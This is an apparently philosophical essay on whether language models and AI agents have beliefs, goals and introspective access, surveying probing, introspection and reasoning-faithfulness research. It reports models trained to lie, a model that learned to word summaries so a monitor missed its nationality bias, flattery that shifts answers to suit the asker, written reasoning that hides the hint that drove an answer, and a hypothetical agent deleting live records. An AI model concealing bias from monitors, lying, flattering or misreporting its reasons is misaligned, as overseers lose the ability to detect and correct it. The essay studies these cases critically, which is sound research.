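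For the model's states to refer to colours, training must also have favoured those states because they match the colours. The match alone is not enough, since some mapping exists between almost any two sets of things. To show that training can meet this requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on human ratings, because raters reward answers for being true. They add that the examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard, even if no one has ever rated the model's answers. Once a prompt has paired several colours with their numbers, the model's next answer can be wrong about a colour.

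Training a network on camera recordings would not automatically improve matters. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its data would be rich in sights and sounds, but it would still only be predicting recordings. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that newer robots are a more interesting case, since training favours some of their internal states because those states help the robots act successfully. They also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop states that track the positions of the pieces and affect which moves they predict.

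A commenter on the post asks how any of this differs from an ordinary controller, such as an oven thermostat. Engineers also adjust the controller until it does what they want, and in both cases people judge whether it has succeeded. This is a good objection, because a rater's approval seems no better than a thermometer's function at explaining how anything first came to be about something. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that they are asking whether a model's states have content of their own, not how content first arose. A child's thoughts about uranium depend on what her teachers thought, but they are still her own thoughts about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière would still have to explain why the controller has no content, or accept that it has a little.

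Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the connection to things in the world is the one that matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that reference is evidence that a model understands language, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference gains us, then. Reference makes error possible. A frog does not understand flies, but its signal can still be false, and the same could hold for the agent's state about the folder.

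### Looking for beliefs inside a model

If a model has beliefs, it should be possible to find them among its internal states. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that asking the model is unreliable, because it may simply produce the sort of answer that its training favoured. With people, we can also infer beliefs from actions. Someone who keeps buying shares presumably believes that their price will rise. In 2023, models did little except produce text, but agents now take actions such as deleting folders, which provide more evidence of this kind.

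Researchers have therefore tried using probes instead of relying on the model's answers. A probe is a small program whose only input is the numbers from one layer of the model as the model processes a statement. Researchers train it on statements they have labelled true or false, then test it on new ones. If it can tell true from false on subjects that weren't in its training data, they may have found where the model registers truth.

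Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt earlier probes on the model LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies classified statements about science correctly 83 per cent of the time when they used the model's last layer. But when the researchers inserted "not" into the science statements, accuracy fell to 41 per cent, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on data that included the original science statements and negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to 53 per cent. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in others.

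In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied a smaller model with 32 layers. They trained a separate probe on each layer, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and scored it on how well it ranked true statements above false ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement ranked above every true one. On negated sentences, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. A natural explanation is that these layers register whether a city and a country go together. Paris and Australia don't, so a probe that relied on this would classify the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked negated sentences well.

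This does not fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers. The models and probes also differed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang, Du and colleagues found that probes carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to harder sets of questions. It seems that at least some models have a state that tracks whether simple factual statements are true, and that the early results were too pessimistic about such statements.

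Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements did worse on slightly harder ones. They used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, although one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's states therefore carried some information about whether the longer statements were true, but not in the form that worked for the shorter ones. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact changed the pattern that marked truth almost completely.

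One would expect a belief to be more stable than this. A person who believes that Munich is in Germany uses the same belief to answer a question about Munich and to count German cities. But Poulis and colleagues tested only small models, looked only at the end of each statement, and could not rule out that a model stores truth in a more complicated form. A model may also have no view on a statement, and a probe limited to "true" and "false" would attribute one to it anyway. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticise the assumptions behind existing probes and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes, which would be an improvement in such cases.

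A successful probe shows that a state carries information about truth, but the model may not use that information. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but, as Hofweber and colleagues remark, the snow knows nothing about wildlife. To show that a state works as a belief, researchers need to change it and see whether the model's answers and actions change accordingly. Research on board games comes closer to this than the truth probes do, because the states that track the pieces affect the model's moves.

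### Confidence as the probability of "yes"

Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of belief that does not require finding any particular state. Suppose someone asks the model, "Is it the case that the folder holds a test copy?" The model gives some probability to "yes" and other ways of agreeing, some to ways of disagreeing, and some to answers that do neither, such as a remark that it cannot see the files. If a is the total probability of agreeing and d is the total probability of disagreeing, the model's confidence in the claim is

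a ÷ (a + d).

Dividing by the sum excludes the evasive answers. If the model gives 0.54 to agreeing, 0.06 to disagreeing and 0.40 to everything else, its confidence is 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.9. Suppose the model is then asked whether the folder does *not* hold a test copy, and it gives 0.24 to agreeing and 0.36 to disagreeing. Its confidence in the negation is 0.24 ÷ 0.60 = 0.4. The two confidences should add up to 1, because exactly one of the claims is true, but their sum is 1.3. The definition allows this by design, and Hofweber and colleagues regard it as a failing in the model, not in the measure.

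They explain why incoherence is a failing with an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. One can score a set of confidences by squaring the distance of each from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and adding the results. A lower score is better. If the folder is a copy, the model scores (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.17. If it isn't, the model scores (0 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 1.17. Confidences of 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1, would score 0.125 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so they are closer to the truth in both. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of confidences, there is a coherent set that scores better in every case. Incoherence is therefore a defect in anything that aims at truth, though not in a model whose only job is to imitate incoherent text.

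The measure fails when a model's answers serve some other aim. Suppose training on ratings has taught the model to please whoever it is talking to. Given the same facts about the folder, the measure assigns the model a confidence of 0.9 when the employee who wants to delete it asks, and 0.3 when a colleague who wants to keep it asks. Removing the evasive answers does not remove the flattery, and it is unclear which figure, if either, is the model's real confidence. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their measure cannot work for a model that is able to lie, because the measure starts from the model's answers.

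Asking a model again in a different setting sometimes helps to show whether it was lying. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported tests of models that researchers had trained to lie. When the researchers asked a model to judge whether its own statements were truthful, its judgments scored 0.82 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best method, which used a model trained for honesty as the judge, scored 0.88. But the researchers had not trained the models to defend their lies consistently, and lies defended that way would be much harder to detect.

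Incoherence is also hard to interpret in a model trained to imitate text. A model that contradicts itself may not be aiming at truth, or it may be accurately reproducing the contradictions in what people write. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion study in which researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues take this mostly as a sign that rational standards have some effect on models, but a pure imitator would presumably show the same result. When the researchers tried to revise the model's beliefs, the outcome fell far short of what an ideally rational agent would have concluded.

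Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that standards for changing one's mind apply to current models. Developers can alter what a model believes by retraining it or editing its parameters, but these changes come from outside the model, like the electric shocks that Toribio contrasted with reasons. Hofweber and colleagues also see nothing that would count as evidence for a model, but this is less convincing for an agent with tools. If the database agent had opened the note, it would have received new information about the folder in the middle of its task, and we could reasonably ask whether it responded sensibly.

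### What would show that an agent has a goal

Hofweber and colleagues leave desires and intentions for later because they are more complicated than belief. One place to start is Papineau's theory, on which a desire is for whatever effect led selection or learning to favour it. The agent's training might have favoured freeing disk space, satisfying the employee or passing a check, and on most jobs the same action does all three. Changing the situation can separate them. If the disk already had plenty of room, an agent that wanted free space would have no reason to delete anything, while one with a habit of deleting test folders would still delete them. If someone locked the folder, an agent that wanted free space would look for another way to make room, such as compressing old files.

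Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend tests of this sort to decide whether a model intends to deceive. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. One of their examples resembles Dennett's dog at the front door. If a dog keeps whining to go out when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests it has only learned that whining works.

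Smith and colleagues apply the distinction to a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided on the loan. Training rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitoring program penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or only acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question. One might, for example, tell the model that nobody is monitoring the summaries. If it then began to mention nationality openly, its earlier wording would look much more like concealment.

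Another test is whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other. Suppose it would rather ask the employee than delete a folder, rather delete the folder than archive it, and rather archive it than ask. No ranking fits these choices, since asking would have to come both above and below archiving. The order of the options can also create the appearance of a preference. If the agent chooses to ask 80 per cent of the time when that option comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, it favours asking by 60 to 40 on average. That is a gap of 20 percentage points, but changing the order shifts the rate of asking by 40. A stable goal should persist when the options are reordered or reworded, and should guide what the agent does as well as what it says it would do.

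An agent that chooses coherently may have goals only in a very thin sense, since even Frankfurt's wanton can rank its options consistently. Incoherent choices do not prove that an agent has no goals, because people's preferences also shift with the wording of a question. Language models pose a harder problem, because a prompt can give them a different role to play. In one test that Smith and colleagues discuss, the model is told that it is a secret service agent guarding a hidden facility under the White House. If it then denies that the facility exists, it may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be following an instruction to act in a story. A prompt can also seem to change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere may be sincere in that context. Smith and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to say what current models believe and want, and that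 there may sometimes be no fact of the matter.

### Roles and useful fictions

An interpretivist would be less troubled by this, because interpretivism holds that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it captures a pattern in what it does. The database agent deleted a folder called "test", and would presumably have left it alone if it had been called "live customers". Someone who says the agent believed the folder was a test copy can predict both results. Vogt (2025), in *AI and Mental States*, contrasts this with the view of the AI researcher Murray Shanahan that language models are not the kind of thing that has beliefs, because they are mathematical models of how tokens are distributed in human writing.

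*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) considers several arguments like Shanahan's that a model is "just" predicting the next token. It finds them too quick because, as with Keshet's argument, describing the mechanism does not settle the matter. The paper suggests that some mental concepts depend on how a system works inside, while belief and desire are "shallow" concepts that depend much less on it. If that is right, a description of the model's arithmetic leaves open whether it believes anything.

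A compromise is to treat the agent's beliefs as part of a useful fiction. To follow *Hamlet*, the audience must understand that Hamlet thinks the king is behind the curtain, but nobody really has that belief. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises two difficulties for treating models this way. The first is that companies design chatbots to seem like people, which makes it hard for users to keep the fiction in mind. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. This shows that many users do not treat it as fiction, though they may be mistaken. The second difficulty is that playing a role normally requires a performer, who has beliefs and goals of her own.

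The agent also differs from Hamlet in what its mistake can explain. Hamlet's mistake explains why Polonius dies in the play, but it cannot explain anything that happens in the theatre. If the actor trips over a real sword, the explanation must mention what the actor herself failed to notice. The agent's supposed mistake about the folder explains why a real firm lost its records. Someone who considers that mistake fictional might say the real explanation lies in the model's numbers and the folder's name, but this does not rule out a mistake by the agent, just as a description of the actor's nerves and muscles would not rule out hers.

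The interpretivist still has to say what has the belief. The same model may treat the folder as a test copy in one conversation and as live data in another, depending on the prompt. If these beliefs belong to the model, it seems to contradict itself, and if they belong to the role it is playing, they disappear when the conversation ends. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about content. The candidates include the underlying model, a part of the system that makes plans, and the whole arrangement of model, memory and tools as it works through a task. For the deletion, the whole arrangement seems the best candidate, because it read the folder's name, kept the assumption and acted on it.

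*Three frameworks for AI mentality* favours attributing beliefs and desires to language models in a limited way and by degrees. An agent might have states enough like beliefs to explain what it does on a single job, but too unstable for anyone to say what it has thought about the firm's records over the past month. This graded view fits the probe results better than a plain yes or no, since some models have states that track simple facts but not slightly harder ones.

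### Which assessments the evidence supports

If teleosemantics or interpretivism is broadly right, we can reasonably call some AI outputs and internal states incorrect in more than a derivative sense. The case is strongest where training rewarded being right about the world, not just sounding right. Someone who agrees with Davidson or Keshet will reject this view, and none of the experiments could change their mind, because the disagreement is about what a belief is. The same goes for an agent's failure to reach a goal. If an agent keeps looking for ways to free disk space after the obvious one is blocked, and the disk stays full, we can say that it failed even if we know little else about what it wants.

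Judgments of rationality need more support, because one false answer about a folder shows very little about how an agent handles evidence. It would be fair to call an agent's confidence levels incoherent if it gave 0.9 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation whoever was asking, as long as its training had given it the aim of being truthful. It would also be fair to say that an agent used its evidence badly if it read the note about the live database and deleted the folder anyway. These criticisms apply to particular agents on particular tasks, and they depend on tests that rule out flattery, role-playing and the imitation of other people's contradictions.

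None of this supports blaming an agent. An agent can have an internal state that tracks whether a folder holds live data, and even guides what the agent does, without being able to understand why losing the data matters to anyone. A perfect probe would show what the agent had registered about the folder, but not whether it could have recognised, before deleting anything, that it ought to check.

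## Whether current AI systems can reflect on what they believe and want

Lewis and Sarkadi wrote in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that reflection was "utterly missing" from mainstream AI. One of their examples was Amazon's recruiting tool, which learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender in technical jobs. A human recruiter with the same habit might have asked herself whether she was being fair, but the tool could not. Language models now comment on their own answers, write out long chains of reasoning and apologise for mistakes. However, they learned from text in which people do these things, so they might only be imitating how people write when they reflect.

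The positions in earlier sections suggest four abilities to test, which the database agent can illustrate:

1. Access: the agent can tell that it is assuming the folder holds a test copy, or that it wants free space above all else.
2. Noticing: it can recognise for itself that a permanent deletion is an occasion to question that assumption. This is roughly Toribio's critical pop-out.
3. Revision: it gives up the assumption when someone shows it the note, but keeps a well-supported one when someone merely insists.
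4. Retention: it still acts on the correction in its next job, as several of Rousse's six capacities would require.

Frankfurt and Davidson would regard access as essential. Philosophers who base responsibility on responding to reasons would not have to require it, but they would still require revision.

### Planting a thought

If a model says it is thinking about bread, the conversation alone cannot show whether this has anything to do with its internal state. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore altered the internal states of Claude models to see whether their reports changed too. The alterations were to a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes on. The main experiment had three steps:

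1. Record the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a pattern that stands for bread.
2. Explain to the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its activations.
3. Add the pattern at one layer, or add nothing in control trials, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.

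When a concept's pattern was planted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the standard Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Opus 4.1 is therefore probably right when it reports a planted concept, but its failure to report one is little evidence that none was planted, because it missed or misnamed about four in five.

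In the successful trials, the model reported a thought before writing anything that could have given the concept away, so it was not just reading its own output. The patterns also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to say yes as the explanation. Lindsey concedes that the experiments give only indirect evidence that the model represents itself as having a thought.

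In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to respond to a sentence with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If Lindsey planted the concept of bread earlier in the text, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for saying it. The model evidently had some access to a trace of what it had been about to say, and used it to answer. But it was fooled as easily as the people who explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

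### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported a planted thought in 4 to 54 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 4 to 32 per cent, depending on the layer. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Neither reported a planted thought in the control trials, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

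When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" three times out of four. If it had partly recognised the planted concepts, its wrong answers should have been related to them, such as "cake" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often make up explanations for what they do.

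Their controls cast doubt on some of the detections. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received a thought, so planting a concept seems to make it answer yes to questions of this type. At one of the more reliable settings, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than either, so a tendency to say yes does not fully explain the detections, but the raw detection rates overstate the effect.

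*Latent Introspection* (2026) cites another study in which models could not reliably tell a change in their activations from a matching change in the text they were reading. This is hard to reconcile with another of Lindsey's results, in which models could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming an unrelated concept planted in their activations during that sentence. Models may be able to distinguish the text from a change in their activations when asked about each separately, but not when they have to work out which one caused something odd.

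*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model detects a planted pattern, mainly in the open model Gemma3-27B. By default, certain features in the later layers make the model answer no when asked whether it detects one. A planted pattern activates other features soon after the point where it enters, and these suppress the features that produce the no. Naming the concept the pattern represents depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting and identifying are different abilities.

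A version of Gemma trained only to continue text claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell whether a thought was present first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Some later training may also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. A model's denial that it has inner states is therefore weak evidence about what it can detect, because it may have been trained to deny them.

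An agent that can notice a stray concept may still not know what it believes, just as someone can notice a tune in her head and have no idea why she distrusts her neighbour. The database agent would need access to its assumption about the folder. Noticing the concept of bread doesn't demonstrate such access, because a concept alone is not an assumption about anything.

Some evidence concerns states that are closer to goals. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky decisions, and found that the models could then describe these tendencies when asked. This would be impressive if the models were reporting their own dispositions, but the training may only have made them more likely to mention risk in any context. One could check this by asking them to describe another model.

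### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A model might also describe itself accurately by drawing on general knowledge of language models, much as someone could guess her own blood pressure from her age and diet. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models for this using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, then separately asked it which was better English.

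In one test, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model, such as one that began training with different random numbers. If the model drew on its own knowledge when it answered, its own probabilities should have been the closer match. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model made no further difference. A similar test on predicting words also found no sign that models have special access to their own knowledge.

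Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. Song and her colleagues objected that other differences between the models might explain the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. For example, if a researcher takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can report that he has a fever, but he has not introspected.

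In one study, four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own "temperature" was high or low. This setting controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. The models nearly always said "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the setting was. Their judgments were no more accurate than chance, and no more accurate for their own sentences than for another model's.

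The temperature test may have been unfair, because the program applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network may contain no information about it. The grammar test is stronger evidence against introspection, because the network certainly contained the relevant information. But accountability probably does not require privileged access. A woman whose roommate understands her prejudices better than she does can still answer for them if she listens to him.

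### The part of a model that it can report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied the newest models in these experiments, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find which parts of its internal state a model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they computed the pattern of activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. At most about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at once.

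The patterns can show something the model does not write. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly", the pattern for "nine" became active, then the pattern for "seven".

To test whether reports depend on these patterns, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. If it was about to say "soccer", they replaced its representation of soccer with that of rugby. They split each representation into a part composed of sayable patterns and a remainder. The sayable part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation. Replacing it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder.

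The researchers identified the sayable part by its effect on what the model says, so the more informative result is that the rest of the model's internal state has little effect on what it says. A model's reports seem to draw on a small part of its internal state, and it uses a lot of information that never reaches that part. For example, when the model had to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, it chose a suitable tense, but the pattern for "past" did not appear. The pattern appeared when the model was asked when the events took place. This may help explain the grammar results, since a model could use a rule to form sentences without being able to consult it when asked.

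### Written reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before answering may not fully explain why it gave that answer. One way to check is to ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor prefers answer B. If the model chooses C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably made the difference, and a full account of its reasons would mention it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models use planted hints but acknowledge them in only a minority of their written reasoning. In a similar experiment from 2023, the correct answer came first in every example the model saw, and the model then tended to choose whichever answer came first.

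The reasoning can still help a model work through a problem, and the model may be able to defend a conclusion that it reached some other way. If a student copies an answer from his neighbour and then writes a valid proof, he has misled us about where he got the answer, but his proof is still a reason to accept it.

The omission is more serious when the unstated reason is bad. Suppose the database agent deletes the folder because the employee seems impatient, but gives as its reason that folder names are usually reliable. Its manager could show it many misleading folder names, and it would still delete files for the next impatient employee. Others can correct an agent by arguing with it only if the reasons it gives affect what it does.

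### Noticing without a prompt

In most of these experiments, researchers ask the model about itself, whereas critical pop-out is supposed to work without prompting. Lindsey planted concepts in Opus 4.1 without explaining the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. With no concept planted, it still said yes 20 per cent of the time. Even this question directs the model's attention to its own state, so the result gives little reason to think it can notice such things unprompted.

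Models do better with problems in the world. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain has gone. The patterns for "unsafe" and "dangerous" were active in Sonnet 4.5 before the user had asked for anything. When the dose was normal, the pattern for "safe" was active instead. In an earlier version of the model, trained only to continue text, the active patterns related only to the pain. So further training seems to have taught the model to pick out something that needs further attention.

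Another of their experiments tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would catch an error in its own answer. They began its answer with a false statement, such as the wrong capital of a country, or with an obviously wrong claim about what someone else would prefer. The model nearly always corrected the error or stopped, and argued for the false claim only 3 per cent of the time.

They also made the model choose an option it had previously rejected, for example on whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The pattern for "BUT" became strongly active, yet the model argued for the option in 88 per cent of cases and never returned to the one it had preferred. It seemed to detect a conflict without acting on it. However, these questions had no agreed answer, so arguing for the other side was not necessarily a mistake.

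Questions with a false premise are a more ordinary test. Suppose an employee asks the agent why the firm moved its customer records to Oslo in March, when it didn't. The agent may question the premise or invent a reason. The test must also include sensible questions, because an agent that objected to everything would catch every false premise. Suppose 20 questions in 100 have a false premise. If the agent objects to 15 of those and only 4 of the other 80, that is evidence that it can tell them apart. If it objects to 15 of those and 60 of the others, it is objecting to three-quarters of each group, so its objections don't show that it can detect a false premise.

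The same goes for questions the model cannot answer. Lindsey notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack and sometimes deny knowledge they have, though earlier research found that they have some ability to estimate what they know. An agent can question the move to Oslo by thinking only about the records, but when it admits that it does not know an answer, it is describing its own state of knowledge. The two tests therefore measure somewhat different things, though a careful agent should pass both.

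### Giving way and being convinced

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, compares how two older models responded when a user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. GPT-3 would say that 3 + 3 is 6, but it would often agree and apologise if told the answer was 7. GPT-4 kept answering 6. This is a clear improvement, but on a very easy question, and it does not contradict Rousse's complaint that models often abandon correct answers under pressure.

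A model that never changed its mind would also pass this test perfectly, but revision requires changing one's mind for good reasons as well as holding firm without them. A better test would take the same wrong answers and give the model a good argument against them in some trials, and merely insist that they are wrong in others. Suppose model A corrects itself 80 times in 100 after a good argument and 70 times in 100 after insistence, while model B does so 60 and 10 times. A is easier to correct, but B responds much more to reasons, because a good argument raises its correction rate by 50 percentage points over insistence, compared with 10 for A.

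Even this comparison needs care, because insistence is sometimes evidence. If the employee says, "No, that folder is live," without explaining how he knows, the agent should take him seriously, because he works there. Arithmetic questions avoid this problem because a user has no inside information about 3 + 3. It would also help to include a bad argument as long and confident as the good one. A model that gave way equally often to both would be responding to length and confidence rather than to the reasoning.

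A model may also accept a correction without acting on it. Fleig-Goldstein describes image generators that, when asked for a room with no elephant, drew one with an elephant. When users pointed this out, the generators apologised and often drew another elephant. Newer generators do better but still make similar mistakes. Language models also tend to use "You're right", "Great point" and "I apologize" interchangeably, whether they have made a mistake or the user has just added something new.

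### Whether a correction lasts

Most language models do not learn permanently from a conversation. Their parameters, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while people use the models. A correction can affect later answers only while it remains in the text the model is processing. Fleig-Goldstein notes that models also tend to make poor use of information from the middle of a long conversation.

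Developers can add a memory that saves notes and puts them into the text of later conversations. After the deletion, for instance, the agent might save the note "Folder names can be misleading, so check before deleting." This kind of memory deserves to be taken seriously even though the note is stored outside the network. A forgetful man who writes his resolutions in a notebook, consults it and acts on them has kept them in every way that matters to other people. But the agent would need to retrieve the note at the right time and apply it to cases it does not mention, such as a mailing list called "test" that contains real customers.

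Retraining makes a more lasting change. Fleig-Goldstein leaves it out when assessing models, comparing their original training to a person's evolution and upbringing. But an agent without a stored memory can keep a correction only through retraining, so it matters whether retraining is more like the reasons or the electric shocks that Toribio describes. Rewarding an agent whenever it pauses before a deletion looks like conditioning, since it makes pausing more likely without explaining why the agent should pause.

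Gurnee and colleagues tried a kind of training that is harder to classify. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with some of Anthropic's published principles in its context, and the researchers then trained it to give the same answers without them. They did not directly train it to do the tasks differently, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Internal patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared during the tasks, and suppressing them largely undid the improvement.

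This is closer to teaching than rewarding the model for pausing would be, because the ethical considerations themselves seem to influence what the model does. But the model was not persuaded to adopt them. The researchers chose the principles and could presumably have used the same method to train in worse ones, much as the sect in an earlier example trained its member to suppress her doubts.

Developers could test whether an agent has learned a reason or only a habit by giving it cases where the two would lead to different actions. Suppose they have trained the agent to pause before deletions because lost data cannot be recovered. They could then ask it to delete a folder that has a verified backup and to send an email to every customer. An agent that had learned only the habit would pause before the deletion but not before the email. One that had learned the reason would pause before the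 email instead, because sending it cannot be undone.

### Staying as good as one's limits allow

Fleig-Goldstein argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and that its behaviour can show whether it is. His own proposal thus avoids the need to find beliefs inside a model, which he thinks will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. A system is "resource-rational" if it uses the best strategy available to it given its goal, surroundings and limits. It has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity if it remains resource-rational when someone changes those limits. He claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for being committed to a goal.

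Suppose the database agent has 20 folders to clear, and needs 3 minutes to read the note in each one saying whether the data is live. Ten of the folders have a 20 per cent chance of being live, and the other ten have a 1 per cent chance. Deleting a copy is worth 1 point, deleting live data costs 50, and leaving a folder alone is worth 0. In an hour, the agent can read every note and delete only the copies, for an average score of

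(10 × 0.8) + (10 × 0.99) = 17.9.

Then someone cuts the time to half an hour, which is enough for only ten notes. On average, deleting one of the riskier folders unread is worth 0.8 − (0.2 × 50) = −9.2, and deleting one of the safer folders unread is worth 0.99 − (0.01 × 50) = 0.49. The best plan is to read the notes in the riskier folders and delete the safer ones unread, which scores

(10 × 0.8) + (10 × 0.49) = 12.9.

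An agent that kept to its old order, read five notes of each kind, and deleted everything else when time ran out would average −34.6. An agent with the meta-reflective capacity would switch to the new plan, and would go back to reading every note if it got its hour back.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that this is sufficient for commitment because such an agent persists when its goal becomes harder and does better when it becomes easier, as we expect of someone who is committed. He argues that it is necessary because an agent that conforms only when doing so is easy is not really committed. Commitments come in degrees, however. One vegan will eat meat if there is nothing else on the menu, and another only if she is starving. If the second gives in only under some of the conditions that make the first give in, her commitment is stronger.

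His account can also distinguish between two people who would both eat meat on a desert island, one who thinks doing so is wrong and one who thinks survival is a fair exception. Training in self-control might help the first person refrain, but it wouldn't change what the second does, because she is already following her principle.

A scheduler, a program that decides which jobs a computer runs and when, is a useful test of the claim that a meta-reflective capacity is sufficient for commitment to a goal. Suppose each job needs 4 gigabytes of memory, and the scheduler divides the available memory by 4 to work out how many jobs to run at once. With 32 gigabytes, it runs eight. If someone removes half the memory, it runs four, which is the best it can do, and it returns to eight when the memory comes back. By Fleig-Goldstein's definition, the scheduler has a meta-reflective capacity with respect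 to memory, and so a limited commitment to finishing jobs.

He would probably accept this. He says that a laptop switching to low-battery mode is engaged in meta-reflection, and that a toaster that fetched bread when it ran out, and ordered more online if there was none in the house, would be committed to making toast. He even says that a stream finding its way around an obstacle has a very weak commitment to running downhill. He thinks none of these is responsible for what it does, because their commitments are weak and their goals limited. The stronger commitments that matter for responsibility are to norms such as those of rationality and ethics.

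But weakness does not seem to be the scheduler's problem. Engineers could strengthen its commitment, by his measure, each time they made it cope with another problem, such as disk failures, slow networks or power cuts, yet it still could not understand why any of the jobs mattered. Restricting responsibility to ethical norms doesn't help much either, because some schedulers divide a computer's time equally among its users. A scheduler that kept doing so however little memory it had would meet his condition for a commitment to equal treatment.

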